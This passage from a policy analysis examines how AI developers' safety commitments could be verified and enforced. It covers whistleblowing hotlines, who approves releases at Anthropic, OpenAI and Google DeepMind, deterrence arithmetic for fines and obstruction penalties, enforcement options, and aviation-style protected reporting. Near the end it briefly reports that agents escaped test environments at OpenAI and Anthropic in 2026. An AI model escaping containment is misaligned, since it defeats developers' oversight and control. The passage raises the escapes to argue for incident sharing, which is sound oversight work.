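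Stubben and Welch's data came from NAVEX, the largest provider of company hotlines, whose customers include Anthropic. NAVEX has put the median at about 1.6 reports per 100 employees a year. A developer with 3,000 staff could expect nearly 50, and a total of zero would suggest that people did not know about the hotline or did not trust it. However, about 55% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Even a trusted hotline might receive just one or two reports a year about a safety framework, so an inspector should ask for the figures by subject.

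Staff will also stop using a hotline if nothing happens to the people it exposes. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, tested hotlines with mild and hesitant punishment, which the study describes as usual in practice. It warns that such hotlines can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

### Who checks the release decision

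At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety policy. Under the 2024 version of that policy, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board, so they have considerable influence over who runs the company but little over any particular release. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

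At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, can delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. Sam Altman sat on the committee when it was set up in 2024 but left a few months later, which made it more independent. OpenAI does not appear to have named any release that the committee stopped. The committee's minutes would show whether it played a part in the delays to GPT-6 Astra.

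Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names several internal councils that may review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, deals with the risks of very powerful AI. These councils can bring in much expertise, but they are part of the company whose models they review. An inspector would have to find out which council handled a given model, because the framework doesn't specify this.

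All three companies have a way to raise safety concerns. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether anyone who receives those concerns has the power to stop a release and has ever used it.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

In July 2025, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, began asking six companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At that point only OpenAI had done so, after the scandal over its exit agreements. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI also asks for results, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them, and how many whistleblowers later left. None of the six published such figures.

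The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports companies' survey answers about their own practice. OpenAI pointed to its public policy, Anthropic and xAI said that their policies were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy the following month. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and lets people report anonymously. Outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use it, which would partly fill a gap in SB 53. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it was following the policy.

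Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan. This is a weakness if the officer helps to approve releases, because a complaint about a rushed approval would go to one of the people who approved the release. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. A board member with no part in release decisions would be a better recipient for both kinds of complaint.

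OpenAI's earlier policy had a similar problem. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The Information reported that OpenAI updated the policy in 2026 and wrote that the change could put pressure on other developers. It also reported that one unnamed company had responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

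By December 2025, the campaign could cite one new policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published their policies in full. AIWI credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That credit is a little generous because Anthropic published its policy two weeks before SB 53 took effect, although the law does not require publication.

SB 53 requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except that a report is not shared with any officer or director it accuses. An inspector can check the board's papers for these reports. If an employee reported a skipped test in March and the next quarter's papers did not mention it, the company probably broke the sharing rule, even if the test had actually been done.

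A legal right to report won't persuade staff to use a channel they distrust. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. AIWI also cites a claim that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the victims even if going straight outside the company were equally risky. The figure also doesn't measure what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation.

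### Admitting a breach

Anthropic has published the clearest admission that a developer broke its own framework. In October 2024, after its first yearly review, it said that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some tests. It also said that standard techniques it had not used might have slightly improved its models' performance in some evaluations. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

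An outsider could hardly have discovered the late tests, so the admission is good evidence that someone at Anthropic was checking. It is much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, since a company has more reason to publicise a three-day delay than a missing test. An inspector could ask for the full list of lapses that the review considered and compare it with what Anthropic published.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable list. Such lists may also become rarer. Breaking a framework was not illegal when Anthropic made its admission, but a large developer that admits to breaking its legally required framework today gives California's Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit.

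### Insiders' knowledge and release dates

The best argument for relying on internal bodies is that their members understand the models and can act at once. A researcher on the testing team may notice a suspicious result that an inspector would take weeks to find. Staff can also speak more freely to colleagues than to officials who might fine the company.

But staff who know about a risk may still be unable to delay a product. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. One person involved told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The tests may have been adequate, but the episode suggests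 that the launch date determined how long the testers had.

Even a completely independent committee can have little to enforce if the company weakens its commitments. The largest developers have weakened theirs, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

METR's three-week assessment of Anthropic's monitoring showed that insiders also miss things. People who build a system tend to share assumptions about how it works, and an outsider may question those assumptions.

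It therefore makes sense to rely on insiders to find problems, but not to let the people responsible for a release decide whether it broke the rules. A legislature could do this by requiring developers to also send the state the quarterly report that SB 53 already makes them prepare for directors. But companies might then discourage people from using the hotline. Stubben and Welch point out that managers may already see a hotline as a liability, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand its records. The state could reduce this risk by asking only for the date, subject and outcome of each hotline report, and requiring the company to keep the full file in case an inspector needs it.

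## Penalties, orders and publicity after a breach is found

A developer will keep honest records and show them to an inspector only if it would lose more by hiding them, which depends on what happens after officials find a breach. If the usual result is a small fine, the developer loses little by breaking its promises. If it can also refuse to answer questions without penalty, it has no reason to help officials find a breach.

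### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*

where *G* is what the company would gain from the breach, *p* is the chance that someone detects it, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the damage to its reputation, measured in lost customers, staff and investment.

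Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $140 million in profit by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty and the reputational damage must together exceed $560 million to deter this. California can claim at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53, so reputational damage would have to make up almost the entire amount. The EU's maximum penalty for this company would be $1.5 billion, which would be enough on its own. But if the company expected to pay a tenth of that maximum, the reputational damage would still have to exceed $410 million.

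Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.37 million a day. Even the smallest of these companies would therefore take in more than the maximum fine each day.

| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $500m a year | Time to earn it at $50bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, wilful or repeated violation: $165,514 | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| California SB 53: $1m per violation | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
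| Illinois SB 315, later violations: $3m | 2 days | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | At least 11 days | 11 days |

The OSHA figure dates from January 2025, when the maximum for an ordinary serious violation was $16,550. A 2015 federal law provides for yearly inflation adjustments to these amounts (OSHA, 2026). SB 53 has no such provision, so its maximum will lose value every year. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

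### Where the formula misleads

The studies of OSHA's inspections found that injuries fell afterwards, even though its fines look trivial in the table. Some employers fix a hazard simply because an inspector has pointed it out. Many breaches come from haste or confusion, and a larger fine does little to deter a manager who doesn't realise the framework requires a test.

The formula also treats the company as one person, although a manager who skips a test may get credit for launching on time while shareholders pay the fine two years later. SB 53 penalises only the company, whereas American financial law makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. A chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years.

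Publicity may also put the least pressure on the developers that most need it, because a developer that markets itself on safety has more reputation to lose from a proven breach than one that has never claimed to be careful.

The most serious problem for verification is that a company can influence *p*. Suppose a developer has broken its framework and an official asks for the records. If it hands them over, it pays *F*. If it withholds them, it pays a penalty for obstruction, *H*, and there is still a chance *r* that the official proves the breach some other way. The company is better off cooperating only if

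*H* > (1 − *r*) × *F*

If the fine for a breach is $100 million and the chance of proof from another source is 40%, the obstruction penalty must exceed $60 million to deter a company from hiding its records. If legislators raised the fine to $500 million, the obstruction penalty would have to exceed $300 million. Raising only the fine would therefore give companies a stronger reason to hide their records.

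The AI Act sensibly lets the European Commission fine a company as much for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model as for the underlying breach, while the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of 6% of turnover for a breach but only 1% for misleading information. California's SB 53 sets no penalty for withholding records from an investigator. The state has to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, and its Attorney General's Office says OpenAI has given it very little in response to them.

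Legislators could also make hiding or deleting records pointless by treating a company that does not produce a record of a test as if it had never run the test.

### Counting violations

The size of a fine under SB 53 depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four kinds of breach: failing to publish or file a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. It ties the fine to the severity of the violation but does not explain how to count violations.

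Suppose a developer skips ten promised tests and sells the model for 90 days before anyone notices. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court treated this as one failure to follow the framework, $10 million if it counted each test, $90 million if it counted each day, and $900 million if it multiplied tests by days. Falsely stating in a transparency report that the tests took place would add at least one more violation.

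Other legislatures have settled this question in the statute. *42 U.S.C. § 17304* (U.S. Congress, 2007), part of a law against manipulating oil markets, originally had the same $1 million maximum but counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. A court might conclude that California's legislators would have written something similar if they had wanted daily penalties. The Attorney General could reply that California's act tells courts to interpret it liberally. Illinois has a daily penalty, but for a different violation. According to METR, the state can charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement.

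Counting penalties by the day can make them much larger. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, BP agreed to fix the refinery's safety problems, but OSHA's inspectors returned in 2009 and found 270 failures to do so. The maximum penalty for each failure was only $7,000 a day, but OSHA counted 30 days for each and proposed $56.7 million. BP agreed the next year to pay $50.6 million.

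California's older consumer laws can also lead to large penalties. The unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising. The case concerned the marketing of pelvic implants, and the trial judge had counted misleading brochures and similar communications separately, at $1,250 each. If a court counted OpenAI's statements about secure testing in the same way, the state could win far more under these laws than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

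### From advice to stoppage

A regulator needs a range of responses, because a lawsuit is too harsh for a missing signature and a fine is too weak for a dangerous model. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed arranging these responses as a pyramid. Officials start with advice and persuasion, which they use most often. If the company does not cooperate, they move up to warnings, penalties and finally the loss of a licence, and they move back down if it starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when the company knows that officials can impose much harsher penalties.

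A regulator's threats have to be believable at each stage of enforcement. If the regulator can only send warning letters or shut the company down, it will mostly send letters, because nobody expects a shutdown over a late safety test.

| Step | Labour inspector under the ILO Convention | California, over AI developers | EU, over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | At the inspector's discretion | None in SB 53 | Structured dialogue |
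| Warning | At the inspector's discretion | None in SB 53, though the Attorney General can write to a company | Preliminary findings, with at least 21 days to reply |
| Order to fix | Within a set time | Only from a court, under other laws | Request for measures; commitments the Commission can make binding |
| Fine | Through legal proceedings | Up to $1m per violation, through a lawsuit | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
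| Stoppage | Immediate order if danger is imminent | Only from a court, under other laws | Urgent interim measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The EU has enforcement measures at every level, from negotiated commitments to fines. In a structured dialogue, a developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the European Commission can make that offer legally binding. The Commission can only "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a developer that refuses.

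In September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could take such steps "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet.

The closest EU equivalent to a labour inspector's stop order is in the July 2026 regulation on procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, based only on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a power to ban a model arguably goes beyond that. The regulation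 gives no example of stopping a dangerous test inside a company.

Only some American labour inspectors can stop work themselves. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area at once, but OSHA has to ask a court. California's workplace inspectors can prohibit the use of a machine or an entire workplace that presents an imminent hazard to employees by attaching a notice to it, and the employer can demand a hearing within 24 hours. This state power would rarely help with an AI model, because the people in danger would usually be members of the public rather than employees.

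California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), as enacted, gives no official a comparable power over models. The only court order it provides for protects a covered employee from retaliation while a case continues. But the act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General can still ask a judge to stop a dangerous activity, as the state has done in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Illinois forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, which is somewhat like a licence, but the penalty of $1,000 a day would probably not force a developer to switch a model off.

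For most breaches of a safety framework, a temporary hold would be more sensible than a recall. If a developer released a model two weeks early by skipping a test, an official could order the developer to suspend the model until the test was finished. That would take away roughly what the developer had gained. The official could let customers use the previous model in the meantime, since a hospital or a bank might depend on the service.

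An Italian case suggests that such an order can work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The order could work because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

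### Press releases and inspections

Publicity is much cheaper than a lawsuit. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this rule to measure how publicity affects other employers.

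Johnson compared what happened around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened around those fined just below it. The two groups had committed similar violations, but only the first group got press releases. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers had no obvious way to aim for a fine just below it.

After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Serious accidents there also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The number is uncertain, since Johnson's 2017 draft put it at "at least 40". OSHA also finds violations only at workplaces it inspects, and Johnson explains in the online appendix that a press release could distort the estimate if it changed which workplaces OSHA inspected.

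Employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, explains that bad publicity probably gives workers more leverage to demand safer conditions, and that unions help them use it.

This probably would not work as well on frontier developers. In slides about the study, Johnson (2022) says the main reason to publicise violations is that people have incomplete information. Employers may not know that they could be fined, and workers and customers may not know how safe a workplace is. Frontier developers know what the law requires, and the press writes about them every day, so another critical article might change little.

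However, much of that coverage consists of allegations that the companies deny, such as the Midas Project's claims about OpenAI. An official finding based on a company's own records would give staff and customers stronger evidence. AI engineers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the leverage that unions give factory workers, though staff with valuable shares may not want to damage the company. OpenAI withdrew its restrictive exit agreements soon after journalists reported them, so publicity can change a frontier developer's behaviour when the facts are specific and embarrassing.

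The figure of 210 inspections does not apply to AI developers in any case, because a press release about a factory can reach hundreds of employers that OSHA will never visit, whereas an AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer. Publicity would be useful mainly for adding to *R* where fines are small.

The effect of publicity may also depend on real penalties. Johnson's draft cites a 2005 study by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, which found that pollution inspections reduced violations across the state when they ended in a fine, but had no detectable effect when they did not.

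California's AI law makes little use of publicity. The state must anonymise and aggregate its yearly summaries of safety incidents and insiders' reports, so they cannot name a company that broke its promises. A lawsuit would name the company, but the Attorney General is unlikely to sue over every breach. Publishing a short notice of each confirmed breach would cost the state almost nothing. The notice would quote the sentence of the framework that the company broke and describe how the company corrected the problem.

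### When penalties discourage records

Heavy penalties can make a company less willing to look for its own mistakes. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that if a company is liable for whatever its staff do wrong, spending more on internal checks deters misconduct but also raises the chance that the company will be punished for what the checks reveal.

Suppose a developer commits 20 minor breaches a year, each carrying a $1 million fine. Without internal checks, outsiders would discover two of them and the company would pay $2 million. If it checked its own logs every night and recorded all 20, an inspector could find them all and it would pay $20 million, so it would have a financial incentive not to check. To remove that incentive, the fine for a breach that the company finds and reports itself would have to be below *p* × *F*, which is $100,000 in this example.

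The choice of which violations to penalise also matters. After OSHA fined companies for record-keeping violations in the late 1980s, large plants reported far more injuries. A regulator of AI developers could likewise fine a missing record heavily and a recorded, corrected mistake lightly or not at all. Companies could still make fewer promises, so legislators would need to set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

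### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

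The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over handling the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in roughly 100,000 a year. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence. The pilot must also have no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection therefore encourages pilots to report mistakes without excusing deliberate violations.

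Leniency for companies is riskier. Under the FAA's separate programme for airlines, a company could avoid a fine if it reported a violation and stopped it at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for several more days, and six of them turned out to have cracks. The public learned of this only because two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI regulator that waived a fine for a skipped test would need to check that the company had since run the test.

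A similar system could help AI developers learn from one another. Agents escaped from test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and an early warning from one company might have led others to check their own environments. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not stop the Attorney General from using them in a lawsuit, so a developer has little reason to report anything the act doesn't require.

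The aviation rules would need some changes. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear the employer than the government, so the system would have to protect the engineer's job as well as reduce the company's fine. Removing names would also hide much less than in aviation, because there are so few developers that a detailed account of an escape could easily identify the company, and perhaps the team. The body that received the reports could send the technical lesson to every developer at once and leave out the date, the model and the name of the test.
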